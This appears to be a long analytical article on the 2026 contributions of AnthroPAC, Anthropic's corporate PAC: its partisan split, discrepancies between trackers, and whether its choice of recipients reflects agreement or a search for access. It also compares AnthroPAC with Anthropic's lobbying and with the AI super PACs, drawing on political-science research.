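AnthroPAC also gave $2,500 to Mike Rogers, but two Republicans with that name were active in 2026: an Alabama congressman who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, and a former Michigan congressman who was running for the Senate. Transformer's list doesn't show which one got the money. The Alabama congressman is more likely, because everyone else AnthroPAC gave to was in Congress.

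Robert Menendez is the New Jersey congressman who appears as Rob Menendez in PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026), a page on political spending by both sides of the AI debate. He is the son of former senator Robert Menendez, whom a jury convicted of bribery in 2024.

AnthroPAC gave $2,500 each to Rick Scott of Florida, Jim Banks of Indiana and Ted Budd of North Carolina, Republicans who voted to object to the count of electoral votes on January 6, 2021. Some of the Democratic employees who fund the PAC may dislike these gifts more than the overall split between the parties.

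### The $7,500 for James Risch

The Idaho senator's total seems to come from two gifts, probably of $5,000 and $2,500, judging by AnthroPAC's usual amounts. The $5,000 gift would have been legal only on or after October 3.

Even so, the total is hard to reconcile with the limits. Idaho held its primary on May 19, and AnthroPAC had not chosen any candidates by late May, so both gifts came after the primary. Once a primary is over, a campaign may accept money for it only to pay off debts from that primary. Without such debts, both gifts would count toward the general election, which had a limit of $5,000.

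Risch's campaign may have had such debts or returned the excess, or Transformer's list may be wrong about one of the gifts. The list doesn't show which election each gift was for.

Rob Wittman of Virginia, Bill Huizenga of Michigan and Tom Emmer of Minnesota also appear to have received two gifts each, but these total only $3,500 per candidate. All four candidates with a second gift are Republicans.

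### Gifts to parties, caucuses and other PACs

AnthroPAC's largest single gifts were the $15,000 payments to the four congressional campaign committees. The National Republican Congressional Committee (NRCC) and the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC) work on House races, and the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) and the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee (DSCC) work on Senate races.

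Next came six groups tied to a caucus or another part of a party, with $5,000 each. Five are Democratic:

- New Democrat Coalition Action Fund, for centrist House Democrats
- Congressional Black Caucus PAC
- CHC BOLD PAC, linked to the Congressional Hispanic Caucus
- ASPIRE PAC, which supports Asian American and Pacific Islander candidates
- Elect Democratic Women

The sixth, House Conservatives Fund, is Republican.

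The other ten committees received $33,500 in total. Most appear to be leadership PACs, which politicians control and use mainly to support other candidates. AnthroPAC can give to a politician's campaign, leadership PAC or both, with a separate limit for each.

Three of the ten have names that suggest a party. Fongress PAC is a pun on the name of Vince Fong, a California Republican. Laurel Lee Victory Fund is named after a Florida Republican. Wild and Wonderful PAC is very probably Republican too, because its name is a West Virginia slogan and all of that state's members of Congress are Republicans. These three received $14,000. Neither Fong nor Lee is among the 81 candidates, so counting only campaigns understates how many politicians AnthroPAC supported.

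The other seven PACs received $19,500 in total, and their party affiliation isn't clear from their names. They are American Security PAC, Americans Making Opportunities PAC, Spike PAC, Alabama First PAC, Expect More Leadership PAC, In The Arena PAC and Winning For America PAC.

Unlike the gifts to candidates, these gifts have dates. The first went out on June 29, almost three months after AnthroPAC registered.

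| Date in 2026 | Republican committees | Democratic committees | Party unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 29 | $15,000 | $20,000 | $2,500 |
| July 7 | $0 | $0 | $4,000 |
| August 6 | $18,500 | $15,000 | $3,500 |
| August 25 | $7,000 | $0 | $3,500 |
| September 18 | $3,500 | $0 | $0 |
| September 25 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $4,500 |
| September 30 | $0 | $0 | $1,500 |
| Total | $49,000 | $55,000 | $19,500 |

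AnthroPAC probably tracked how much it was giving to each party. On August 6 it gave to both parties' Senate campaign committees. On September 25 it gave $5,000 each to the New Democrat Coalition's fund and the House Conservatives Fund. Its running totals for the two parties, counting only committees whose party is clear, never differed by more than $9,000.

The House campaign committees are the exception to this pattern. The NRCC received its $15,000 on June 29, but the DCCC didn't receive its contribution until September 25. In August, the contributions to these two committees alone would have made AnthroPAC appear to favor Republicans.

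The two payments to Fongress PAC may be one payment listed twice. The gifts on Transformer's list add up to $81 more than AnthroPAC reported spending through October 14. Since gifts count as spending, the list must include a duplicate, a check that AnthroPAC canceled or a gift from after October 14. Removing one $3,500 payment to Fongress PAC would resolve the discrepancy and leave about $3,400 for bank fees and other small costs. If AnthroPAC amends its report, the list should change too, because Transformer automatically replaces amended filings.

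The two sums are so close that the committee must have made nearly all of its gifts to candidates by October 14. Its spending up to that day included almost nothing else.

### How even was the split?

The table below lists Mike Rogers among the House candidates on the assumption that he is the Alabama congressman.

| Measure | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | 43 | 38 |
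| Money to all candidates | $104,000 | $94,250 |
| Money to House candidates | $64,500 | $44,750 |
| Money to senators and Senate candidates | $39,500 | $49,500 |
| Money to candidates whose races were in 2026 | $86,500 | $56,750 |
| Money to candidates in close races | $7,500 | $9,750 |
| Money to the four campaign committees | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Money to caucus and similar groups | $5,000 | $25,000 |
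| Money to leadership PACs and similar committees, where the party is clear | $14,000 | $0 |
| All money where the party is clear | $153,000 | $149,250 |

AnthroPAC came close to an even split in both numbers and dollars. The difference in money to candidates was $9,750, mostly because of the $7,500 given to Risch. Including gifts to other committees, the difference was $3,750, or about 1% of everything AnthroPAC gave.

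The seven committees whose party is unclear have little effect on the split between the parties. Republicans received 54% of the total if all seven are Republican, and Democrats received 52% if all seven are Democratic. Removing the possible duplicate payment would reduce the Republican total by $3,500 and make the two parties' totals almost exactly equal.

The total was split evenly between the parties, but the chambers differed. Republicans received 59% of the money in the House, while Democrats received 56% in the Senate. Gifts to caucus groups favored Democrats by five to one. Gifts to leadership PACs partly offset this, since all the leadership PACs whose party is clear are Republican.

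The imbalance is larger among recipients who were running in 2026. Senators serve six-year terms, so about two-thirds of them are not up for election in a given election year. Eighteen of AnthroPAC's recipients were senators who were not up in 2026. Eleven were Democrats, including Schumer, Schiff and Mark Kelly, and seven were Republicans, including Bernie Moreno and Tim Sheehy. Together the 18 received $55,000, more than a quarter of the money for candidates.

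Democrats received $37,500 of that $55,000. Republicans received 60% of the money that went to candidates running in 2026, so a Democrat could argue that AnthroPAC did more to help Republicans win in November. But a gift to a senator who isn't running until 2028 or 2030 still counts as a gift to that senator's party, and the senator can save the money for the next campaign.

### Safe seats and close races

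Less than a tenth of the money for candidates went to people in close races, judging by the previous election. Nine House members on the list won by less than seven percentage points in 2024. Seven are Democrats: Marcy Kaptur of Ohio, Derek Tran of California, Don Davis of North Carolina, Gabe Vasquez of New Mexico, Kristen McDonald Rivet of Michigan, and Vicente Gonzalez and Henry Cuellar of Texas. The two Republicans are Zach Nunn of Iowa and Tom Barrett of Michigan.

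Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, is in the same group. The state's governor appointed him to the Senate in 2025, and he had to defend the seat in a special election. Ohio had elected a Democrat to the Senate as recently as 2018.

These ten people received $17,250. The 2024 margins are an imperfect guide because Texas, California, North Carolina and Ohio redrew their House districts afterward. A different definition of a close race would add or remove a few names, but the total would still be small.

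By this measure, the two parties received nearly the same total, but the three Republicans got $2,500 each while the seven Democrats got between $1,250 and $1,500 each. On average, those seven got about half as much as the other Democrats on the list. AnthroPAC gave its largest gifts to Democrats at little risk of losing.

If the Mike Rogers on the list is the Senate candidate from Michigan, the Republicans' total in close races rises to $10,000, slightly more than the Democrats' $9,750.

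AnthroPAC probably did more for close races by giving to the parties' four campaign committees than by giving directly to candidates. The committees exist to win seats, so they concentrate on races that either side could win. AnthroPAC gave them $60,000, divided equally, which was more than three times what it gave directly to the ten candidates.

### Money still unspent in mid-October

On October 14, less than three weeks before the election, AnthroPAC had $82,268 left, a fifth of what it had raised. It could have given the money to candidates in the last weeks of the campaign or kept it for 2027, when the new Congress starts work.

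Transformer's figures from December 1 don't include the next report, which was due on December 3 and covered October 15 to November 23. If AnthroPAC had given all of the remaining money to one party, that party's share of the PAC's total giving could have risen to just over 60%.

### Why another tracker shows $62,000

PaidForPolitics reports that AnthroPAC gave $62,000 to campaigns, less than a third of Transformer's figure. It doesn't explain the number, but two possible explanations can be ruled out.

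Gifts to other political committees don't explain the gap, because PaidForPolitics's totals and Transformer's $198,250 both leave them out. AnthroPAC's gifts to candidates would still come to $143,250 without the 18 senators who weren't running in 2026, whom PaidForPolitics might have skipped because it covers that year's races.

The most likely explanation is that PaidForPolitics had not yet loaded all of AnthroPAC's reports. Its data on outside spending run through November 11, but it gives no end date for its data on contributions to campaigns. A figure of $62,000 would be plausible for the first weeks of giving. AnthroPAC had raised $119,019 by late May, enough to cover both $62,000 for candidates and the $37,500 it gave to other committees on June 29.

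Transformer's figure is more reliable because it fits what AnthroPAC reported spending. If only $62,000 had gone to campaigns, about $136,000 of the committee's spending would be unaccounted for. Transformer also links each gift to an FEC record.

The error affects comparisons between AnthroPAC and the PACs of older technology companies. PaidForPolitics lists $893,000 in gifts to campaigns from Google's PAC, $859,000 from Amazon's and $587,000 from Microsoft's. By its count, Google's PAC gave 14 times as much as AnthroPAC. With Transformer's figure for AnthroPAC, Google's PAC gave about 4.5 times as much, though PaidForPolitics may also be undercounting Google. The older PACs could give throughout the two-year election cycle, while AnthroPAC's reported gifts span less than five months.

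### How the recipients did in November

At most 63 of the 81 recipients were on the ballot in November, because the other 18 were senators in the middle of their terms. No one appears to have published how many won.

Citation Needed's *Elections*, a tracker of AI industry money, gives results for six of them. The ratings are from late October and come from the Cook Political Report, which forecasts elections.

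| Candidate | Race | Rating | From AnthroPAC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katherine Clark (D) | House, Massachusetts | Solid Democratic | $3,500 | Won |
| Ben Ray Luján (D) | Senate, New Mexico | Solid Democratic | $3,500 | Won |
| Sam Liccardo (D) | House, California | Solid Democratic | $2,000 | Won |
| Tom Cotton (R) | Senate, Arkansas | Solid Republican | $2,500 | Won |
| Ashley Moody (R) | Senate, Florida | Likely Republican | $2,000 | Won |
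| Zach Nunn (R) | House, Iowa | Lean Democratic | $2,500 | Lost |

All six results matched the ratings, so five wins out of six is no evidence that AnthroPAC's money helped. A high success rate across the whole list would not be evidence either, since most of the recipients held safe seats. The six are also not a representative sample, because they come from a part of the tracker that covers only races without spending by the AI super PACs it follows.

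Nunn may not be the only Republican recipient who lost. Republicans did badly in the races where outside groups spent heavily, according to PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026). By November 13, 3% of the Senate Leadership Fund's $345.1 million in decided races had backed the winner. The share was 4% for the Congressional Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for House Republicans, compared with 100% for the Democratic group WinSenate and 91% for its House counterpart, House Majority PAC. Among AnthroPAC's other Republican recipients, Barrett and Husted were the most at risk of losing.

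AnthroPAC was also a minor donor to the six candidates, even within its own industry. Citation Needed counts $606,760 in direct contributions to them from AI companies, executives and other industry-linked donors. AnthroPAC gave them $16,000, equal to less than 3% of that amount. Nunn, who had the hardest race of the six, received $2,500 from AnthroPAC, compared with $146,751 from the industry as a whole.

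## Agreement or access: how recipients were chosen and what such gifts buy

Anthropic does not appear to have explained how AnthroPAC picks candidates. In April the Washington Examiner reported that the committee would back candidates who "align with Anthropic's interests" in shaping federal AI policy. That could mean rewarding lawmakers who already share Anthropic's views, or seeking access by giving to lawmakers who have power over the company, whatever their views, so that they will listen to its lobbyists.

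If AnthroPAC rewards agreement, its money should go to lawmakers who wrote bills Anthropic likes, including junior members, and to promising challengers who share its views, while opponents should get nothing. If it seeks access, the money should go to committee chairs, senior minority members and party leaders, including some who have worked against the company's positions. Gifts to powerful lawmakers who agree with Anthropic fit both explanations, so gifts to allies with little power or to powerful opponents are better evidence of the PAC's motive.

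### What Anthropic wants from Congress

The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, is the fullest statement of the company's aims. It would cover developers that use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that makes the other three worse.

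Much of the framework concerns transparency. Developers would publish a safety plan, a report on each major new model, and an overall risk report at least every six months. They would tell a government agency about serious incidents within 15 days. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted risk report and publish a review of it. Anthropic also wants the government to have some way to block dangerous models, but it lists several options without choosing one.

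Anthropic opposes federal preemption of state AI laws unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as the framework. Even then, it wants the federal law to replace state rules only on the specific subjects it covers, and it does not want compliance to protect a company from state lawsuits. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) contrasted this with President Trump's call for Congress to override state rules. But the company has never opposed preemption outright. In 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had long preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws, and Anthropic made the same point when it endorsed SB 53, Scott Wiener's California bill.

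The company's third aim is tighter export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Anthropic repeated this aim in July when it announced its second gift to Public First Action. Anthropic says it wants the controls to keep democracies ahead of authoritarian states. They would also slow its Chinese competitors, which gives it a commercial reason to support them.

In October, however, Politico published a leaked, confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.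 Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license.

The June framework included going through a court as an option. The missing license is harder to reconcile with that framework, in which Anthropic had suggested exploring a licensing system and warned that companies might shop for lenient evaluators. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic replied that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A lawmaker could therefore have agreed with Anthropic's public position and still disliked the bill its lobbyists were circulating.

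The company's demands have since grown. In November, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for evaluators who work inside AI companies and for speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. AnthroPAC had made nearly all its reported gifts by then, so these proposals can't explain those gifts.

### Ten recipients

The table lists five Republicans and five Democrats with a record on AI who received money from AnthroPAC. The amounts come from Transformer.

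| Recipient | Amount | Post in Congress | Record on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte (R) | $3,500 | Chairs the House subcommittee on research and technology; member of Energy and Commerce | Co-wrote bills for independent audits of AI developers; supports preemption |
| Brett Guthrie (R) | $3,500 | Chairs House Energy and Commerce | Led the committee that wrote the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws |
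| Tom Cotton (R) | $2,500 | Chairs Senate Intelligence | Introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters verify where advanced chips end up |
| Jim Banks (R) | $2,500 | Senate Armed Services and Banking | Introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers serve US buyers before China |
| Pete Ricketts (R) | $2,000 | Senate Foreign Relations and Banking | Introduced the SAFE Chips Act to stop the government from loosening chip controls |
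| Maria Cantwell (D) | $3,500 | Senior Democrat on Senate Commerce | Fought the moratorium; sponsored a bill to give a federal AI safety institute a basis in law |
| Chuck Schumer (D) | $3,500 | Senate minority leader | Held a series of closed forums on AI for senators in 2023 |
| Richard Blumenthal (D) | $3,500 | Senate Armed Services and Judiciary | Co-wrote a bill to make developers submit advanced models for government testing |
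| Ted Lieu (D) | $3,500 | Vice chair of the House Democratic caucus | Led the House task force on AI with Obernolte in 2024 |
| Mark Warner (D) | $2,500 | Senior Democrat on Senate Intelligence | Co-wrote a bill to track AI security incidents |

Six of the ten recipients clearly support at least one of Anthropic's three aims: Cotton, Banks and Ricketts on chips, and Cantwell, Blumenthal and Warner on safety or state laws. In February Bloomberg reported that an AI safety super PAC tied to Public First Action would also run advertisements for Ricketts, promoting his support for export controls.

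This is weaker evidence than it looks that the PAC chose recipients for their agreement with Anthropic, because the company's positions on chips and the moratorium are popular in Congress. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block exports of advanced chips. The bill's sponsor, committee chairman Brian Mast, received $2,500 from AnthroPAC. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium, so nearly any senator the PAC picked would have voted Anthropic's way.

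Obernolte's record is the most mixed. On June 4 he released a draft bill he had written with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). It would require audits of the largest AI developers twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026), but it would also ban states from regulating the development of AI models for three years (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026).

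Public Citizen, in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026), called that trade a "disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft contained the best federal safety framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the preemption. Anthropic published its own conditions for preemption six days after the draft came out.

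In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on audits and transparency reports as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Like Anthropic's framework, it applies only to developers that spend heavily on AI research. Obernolte had by then offered Anthropic much of what it wanted on transparency, and he was one of the House members best placed to write the final law, so the $3,500 he received could reflect either agreement with him or a wish for access.

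### Friends without power

AnthroPAC gave nothing to Alex Bores or Scott Wiener, though both had championed state laws on AI transparency and Anthropic had publicly endorsed Wiener's. If the PAC chose recipients because they agreed with Anthropic, both should have been near the top of its list.

Bores's omission is the weaker evidence, because he lost his primary before AnthroPAC's first dated gifts. Anthropic's employees were also giving generously to both men directly, so the PAC had less reason to give. But the omission fits a wider pattern, since nearly all the recipients already sat in Congress. A candidate who agreed with Anthropic but held no federal office had almost no chance of receiving a gift.

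Trahan is a closer comparison because she co-wrote both bills with Obernolte and already had a seat in the House. Obernolte got $3,500 and she got nothing. The obvious difference is that his party controlled the House and he chaired a subcommittee.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was Blumenthal's partner on the testing bill and also opposed the moratorium. AnthroPAC gave Blumenthal $3,500 and Hawley nothing, although Hawley was in the majority. Neither agreement nor access explains that well. Some members of Congress refuse money from company PACs, so a politician may be missing from the list of recipients by their own choice rather than AnthroPAC's.

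### Opponents with power

Guthrie is the clearest opponent on the list. His committee put the ten-year moratorium, which Anthropic lobbied against, into the 2025 budget bill. Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican who received $1,500, introduced a separate bill later that year to suspend state AI laws temporarily. AnthroPAC would not have chosen either of them if it wanted to reward agreement on preemption.

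All the House Republicans on the list voted for the budget bill in May 2025, when it still included the moratorium. Their votes are weak evidence of their views on AI, because the bill also contained most of Trump's tax and spending program and only two House Republicans voted against it. Their inclusion on the list does show that AnthroPAC didn't treat that vote as disqualifying.

The strongest evidence that AnthroPAC chose recipients for access comes from its gifts to committee leaders. Ten committees handle most of Congress's work on AI, defense, intelligence and export controls. The table shows what AnthroPAC gave to the campaigns of their chairs, all Republicans, and their most senior Democrats.

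| Committee | Chair | Senior Democrat |
|---|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce | Brett Guthrie, $3,500 | Frank Pallone, $2,500 |
| House Science | Brian Babin, $0 | Zoe Lofgren, $2,000 |
| House Armed Services | Mike Rogers, probably $2,500 | Adam Smith, $2,000 |
| House Foreign Affairs | Brian Mast, $2,500 | Gregory Meeks, $2,500 |
| House Intelligence | Rick Crawford, $1,000 | Jim Himes, $2,000 |
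| Senate Commerce | Ted Cruz, $0 | Maria Cantwell, $3,500 |
| Senate Banking | Tim Scott, $0 | Elizabeth Warren, $0 |
| Senate Armed Services | Roger Wicker, $0 | Jack Reed, $3,500 |
| Senate Foreign Relations | James Risch, $7,500 | Jeanne Shaheen, $0 |
| Senate Intelligence | Tom Cotton, $2,500 | Mark Warner, $2,500 |

AnthroPAC gave to 14 of these 20 people, counting Rogers. It gave to about 15% of Congress as a whole, so a random selection would have included about three of them. The 14 received $40,000 in total, a fifth of the money for candidates. The largest total went to Risch, who is not known for legislation on AI but chairs a committee that matters to an AI company.

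AnthroPAC also gave to members of two committees at higher rates than to other members of their chambers. Based on rosters from the start of the Congress in 2025, it gave to 13 of the 54 members (24%) of House Energy and Commerce, which handles most bills on AI and preemption, compared with 10% of other House members. It gave to 11 of the 24 members (46%) of Senate Banking, compared with 24% of other senators, although neither of that committee's leaders received anything.

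Senate Banking matters to Anthropic because it oversees export controls. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed such controls on the company, its models went offline, and it had to negotiate with the administration, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). AnthroPAC's first dated gifts went out the same month. The PAC may have planned them earlier, but the episode shows how much the company had at stake with these senators.

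The board seems to have chosen recipients mostly for the offices they hold, but with some regard for their views. Many recipients favor chip controls, and the PAC did not give to Cruz, who led the Senate's effort to pass the moratorium. A PAC that cared only about access would have wanted to give to him, because he chairs the Senate committee with the most influence over AI bills.

In *Buying Time* (1990), Richard Hall and Frank Wayman described a strategy that combines the two. They argued that interest groups give to sympathetic members of the relevant committee to get them to work harder on an issue, not to change their minds. In the three House committees they studied, contributions were associated with more activity by members already inclined to help. Gifts to Cantwell, Cotton and Ricketts fit that account, while gifts to Guthrie and Baumgartner look more like an attempt to keep access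 to the other side.

### Does a contribution get a donor a meeting?

The best direct evidence that donors get better access comes from an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, published as *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A liberal advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members about a bill. The attendees had all donated to campaigns, but the group told only a randomly chosen set of offices this. It sent the other offices an otherwise identical request that described the attendees as constituents.

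Of the offices that knew they would be meeting donors, 12.5% offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% of those that thought they would be meeting ordinary constituents. Offices were randomly assigned to receive one message or the other, so the difference can't be due to donors living in friendlier districts or asking more skillfully.

Those percentages represent only about a dozen meetings in total, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But *A Foot in the Door* (2000), an older experiment by Michelle Chin, Jon Bond and Nehemia Geva, found that having a PAC made little difference when congressional offices considered hypothetical meeting requests, while coming from the member's district helped a great deal. Kalla and Broockman's result deserves more weight because their offices were deciding about real meetings. However, their donors were individual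 constituents, and most people who represent a PAC are lobbyists.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to Anthropic. The constituents in the 2016 study had almost no chance of meeting someone senior unless they were identified as donors. Anthropic is one of the best-known companies in the world, its products are a matter of national security, and senior White House officials met Amodei during a lawsuit. A committee chair would probably take its call without a contribution. Contributing may instead bring such a company more frequent or friendlier contact, but no one has measured that effect as cleanly as the 2016 study measured access.

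### Companies act as if access matters

Another group of studies examines how donors respond when a legislator's power changes. In *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?* (2018), Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall matched contributions with committee assignments in all 99 state legislative chambers from 1988 to 2014. They compared the change in contributions to legislators who joined a committee with the change for colleagues who hadn't joined it. Interest groups gave more to new members of the committees that regulated them, and also shifted considerable sums to legislators who gained procedural powers, such as deciding which bills get a vote.

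Eleanor Neff Powell and Justin Grimmer studied the reverse case in *Money in Exile* (2016). When a party loses many seats in Congress, it also loses places on committees, and some of its members are forced off theirs. These members still have the same views and the same voters, but business PACs with an interest in the committee's work cut their contributions to them, which suggests that the PACs had been paying for the seat rather than the person.

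AnthroPAC has been through only one election, so nobody can apply this test to it until the new Congress. If Guthrie or Risch moved to a less relevant committee and AnthroPAC stopped giving to them, that would be much stronger evidence that it gives to gain access than a single list of recipients is.

These studies show what donors hope for but not that they get it, since companies could keep paying for access out of habit or because their competitors do.

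### Votes, bill texts and company value

The evidence that contributions change votes is much weaker. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of votes in Congress. In three out of four cases, contributions either had no statistically significant effect or seemed to push votes in the wrong direction. The puzzle in the title is that companies would be foolish to give as little as they do if a few thousand dollars could buy a law worth billions.

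Others read the same kind of evidence differently. Douglas Roscoe and Shannon Jenkins (2005) combined the results of earlier studies and concluded that contributions affected about a third of votes. Thomas Stratmann (2002) avoided one common problem by following the same House members across two votes, in 1991 and 1998, on whether to repeal limits on what banks could do. An extra $10,000 from banks was associated with an increase of about eight percentage points in a member's chance of voting their way. But banks might have given more to members they knew were changing their minds.

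The main difficulty in all this work is establishing causation. Groups give to politicians who already agree with them, so votes those politicians would have cast anyway will look bought. The same problem applies to AnthroPAC's recipients. If Ricketts votes for tighter chip controls in 2027, AnthroPAC's $2,000 won't be the reason, since he proposed them in 2025.

Floor votes may also fail to show a lobbyist's influence, because lobbyists often want to change a bill's wording slightly or prevent a hearing. In *Fundraising for Favors?* (2018), Amy McKay compared lobbyists' written requests on the 2009 health care bill with amendments proposed by senators on the Finance Committee. A senator's amendments were more likely to include a lobbyist's request when the lobbyist had held a fundraiser for that senator. Wording matters a great deal in preemption, as the argument over Anthropic's leaked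 draft showed.

A third approach tests whether companies become more valuable when the candidates they supported win. *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), by Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch, compared companies whose candidates barely won with those whose candidates barely lost. The stock market valued the two groups about equally, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out large benefits. Pat Akey (2015) had used a similar method on close special elections to Congress and found returns 3% higher for companies that had supported the winner. *Quid Pro Quo?* covered far more elections, including races for governor and state legislatures, so its result is the more reliable guide to the average company.

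Neither study applies very well to AnthroPAC. Both measure what a company gains when its candidate wins a close race, and AnthroPAC gave less than a tenth of its candidate money to people in close races. Neither method would detect a favor from someone who was certain to win.

### A $2,500 check beside the lobbying budget

The median AnthroPAC gift, $2,500, is trivial for a Senate campaign. Winning Senate candidates in 2022 spent an average of more than $26 million, according to OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money. That is about 10,000 times the size of the gift. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, raised a record $64 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to a Politico report that Shultz cites. That is about $2,500 every five minutes.

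Winning House campaigns cost less, averaging about $2.8 million in 2022, but $3,500 is still only about one dollar in 800. No candidate would change position to keep a gift of that size. A politician might still remember who came to a fundraiser, though, and hundreds of gifts from companies with similar interests can add up to a sum that a politician would want to keep.

Anthropic reported spending nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, about ten times what AnthroPAC gave to all candidates in the whole election. By the end of June the company had spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying that year, more than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025. In the second quarter OpenAI spent $1.2 million, Microsoft $2.69 million, Google $3.57 million and Meta $5.99 million, according to Axios.

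Anthropic lobbied on topics handled by the committees that AnthroPAC favored. According to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), the first-quarter topics included Defense Department procurement, supply chain risk and acceptable use policies, the subjects of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. In the second quarter, its lobbyists focused on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. They met lawmakers in both chambers and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. AnthroPAC's gifts probably support this work.

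Success in lobbying is as hard to attribute as a vote. In 2025 Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* predicted that Anthropic's efforts against the moratorium would probably make little difference, because the measure already faced high hurdles. The moratorium then failed by 98 votes, a margin that suggests Anthropic would have got the result it wanted even without those efforts.

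In October 2026 the company extended its political work to the 2028 presidential race. *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026) describes a job advertisement for someone to build a program that will brief candidates in both parties on AI policy "on equal terms" and prepare Anthropic's executives to talk to them. The same team will run the company's political funding program, which presumably includes AnthroPAC.

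Candidates who take part in the briefings will know that the team advising them also has a say in who gets money, which makes the briefings harder to see as purely educational. But AnthroPAC may give a presidential candidate no more than $5,000 per election, which matters even less in a presidential race than in a Senate one.

### Buying influence, or taking part in politics?

Critics see a company trying to influence the people who will regulate it. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, a nonpartisan group that monitors corporate political spending, told Forlini he had never seen such a formal program for presidential candidates. He interpreted it as an attempt at "shaping or staving off government regulation or oversight".

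The leaked bill is the best example for this argument. While AnthroPAC was giving money to members of the committees that would handle AI legislation, Anthropic was privately offering Congress a draft that was weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act. According to Stanciuc, Bullock said that without licenses, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nobody has shown that a contribution helped the draft get a hearing. Critics point out that Anthropic had, at the same time, an interest in the rules, contact with the people writing them, and a fund for their campaigns.

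Defenders can answer that nearly every large company takes part in politics this way, and that a PAC is the most transparent way to do it. Each gift is small and capped by law, and the public can easily look up the recipients and the larger donors to the PAC. The research also gives little reason to think such small sums change votes.

They can also point out that Anthropic is asking for rules that would bind Anthropic itself. That is unusual for a company accused of buying off its regulators, but it isn't a complete defense, because a company may favor rules that it already meets and its competitors don't. The revenue and spending thresholds in the June framework limit this concern because they would exempt startups, but they don't settle how the rules would affect Anthropic's large rivals.

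The defenders' argument is strongest on the size of the gifts and weakest on disclosure. The public can see every contribution AnthroPAC makes to a candidate, but federal lobbying reports list only the chamber or agency a company contacted, not the individual lawmakers. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Anthropic's lobbyists met with the 81 recipients more often than with their colleagues, which is the main pattern one would expect if the gifts bought access.

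## Direct contributions and outside spending: AnthroPAC beside the AI super PACs

The fairest comparison for AnthroPAC is with other company PACs, because they give under the same law. By mid-November 2026, Microsoft's PAC had given $587,000, Amazon's $859,000 and Google's $893,000, according to PaidForPolitics. AnthroPAC gave campaigns $198,250, about a third of Microsoft's total and less than a quarter of Amazon's or Google's.

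OpenAI had no company PAC when Transformer looked into the industry's political giving in May 2026, but its people gave to some of the same politicians as AnthroPAC. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave $7,000 to one of them, Senator Mark Warner, and OpenAI employees gave Warner another $18,000, according to Mission Local. A company with rich employees can rely on their individual donations instead of a PAC if it doesn't need the money given in its own name.

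Meta has a company PAC, but PaidForPolitics doesn't include it in its group of AI and technology company PACs, so there is no comparable 2026 figure.

Together, AnthroPAC and the PACs of Google, Amazon and Microsoft gave campaigns about $2.5 million. The two main networks of AI super PACs spent $62.8 million supporting or opposing federal candidates, about 25 times as much.

### Leading the Future

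Leading the Future started in August 2025. It supports light regulation of AI and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Its lead committee funds two other super PACs instead of buying election advertising itself. Think Big supports Democrats, and American Mission supports Republicans.

*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists the main donors to Leading the Future. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. Together, these donations made up nearly all the money the network had reported by the end of March 2026. The Brockmans gave their own money, though journalists often describe Leading the Future as OpenAI's super PAC. The couple also gave about $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump.

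Think Big and American Mission spent money on 51 candidates. They opposed only one, Alex Bores, and spent an average of about $560,000 on each of the 50 they supported. AnthroPAC's average contribution to a candidate was less than $2,500.

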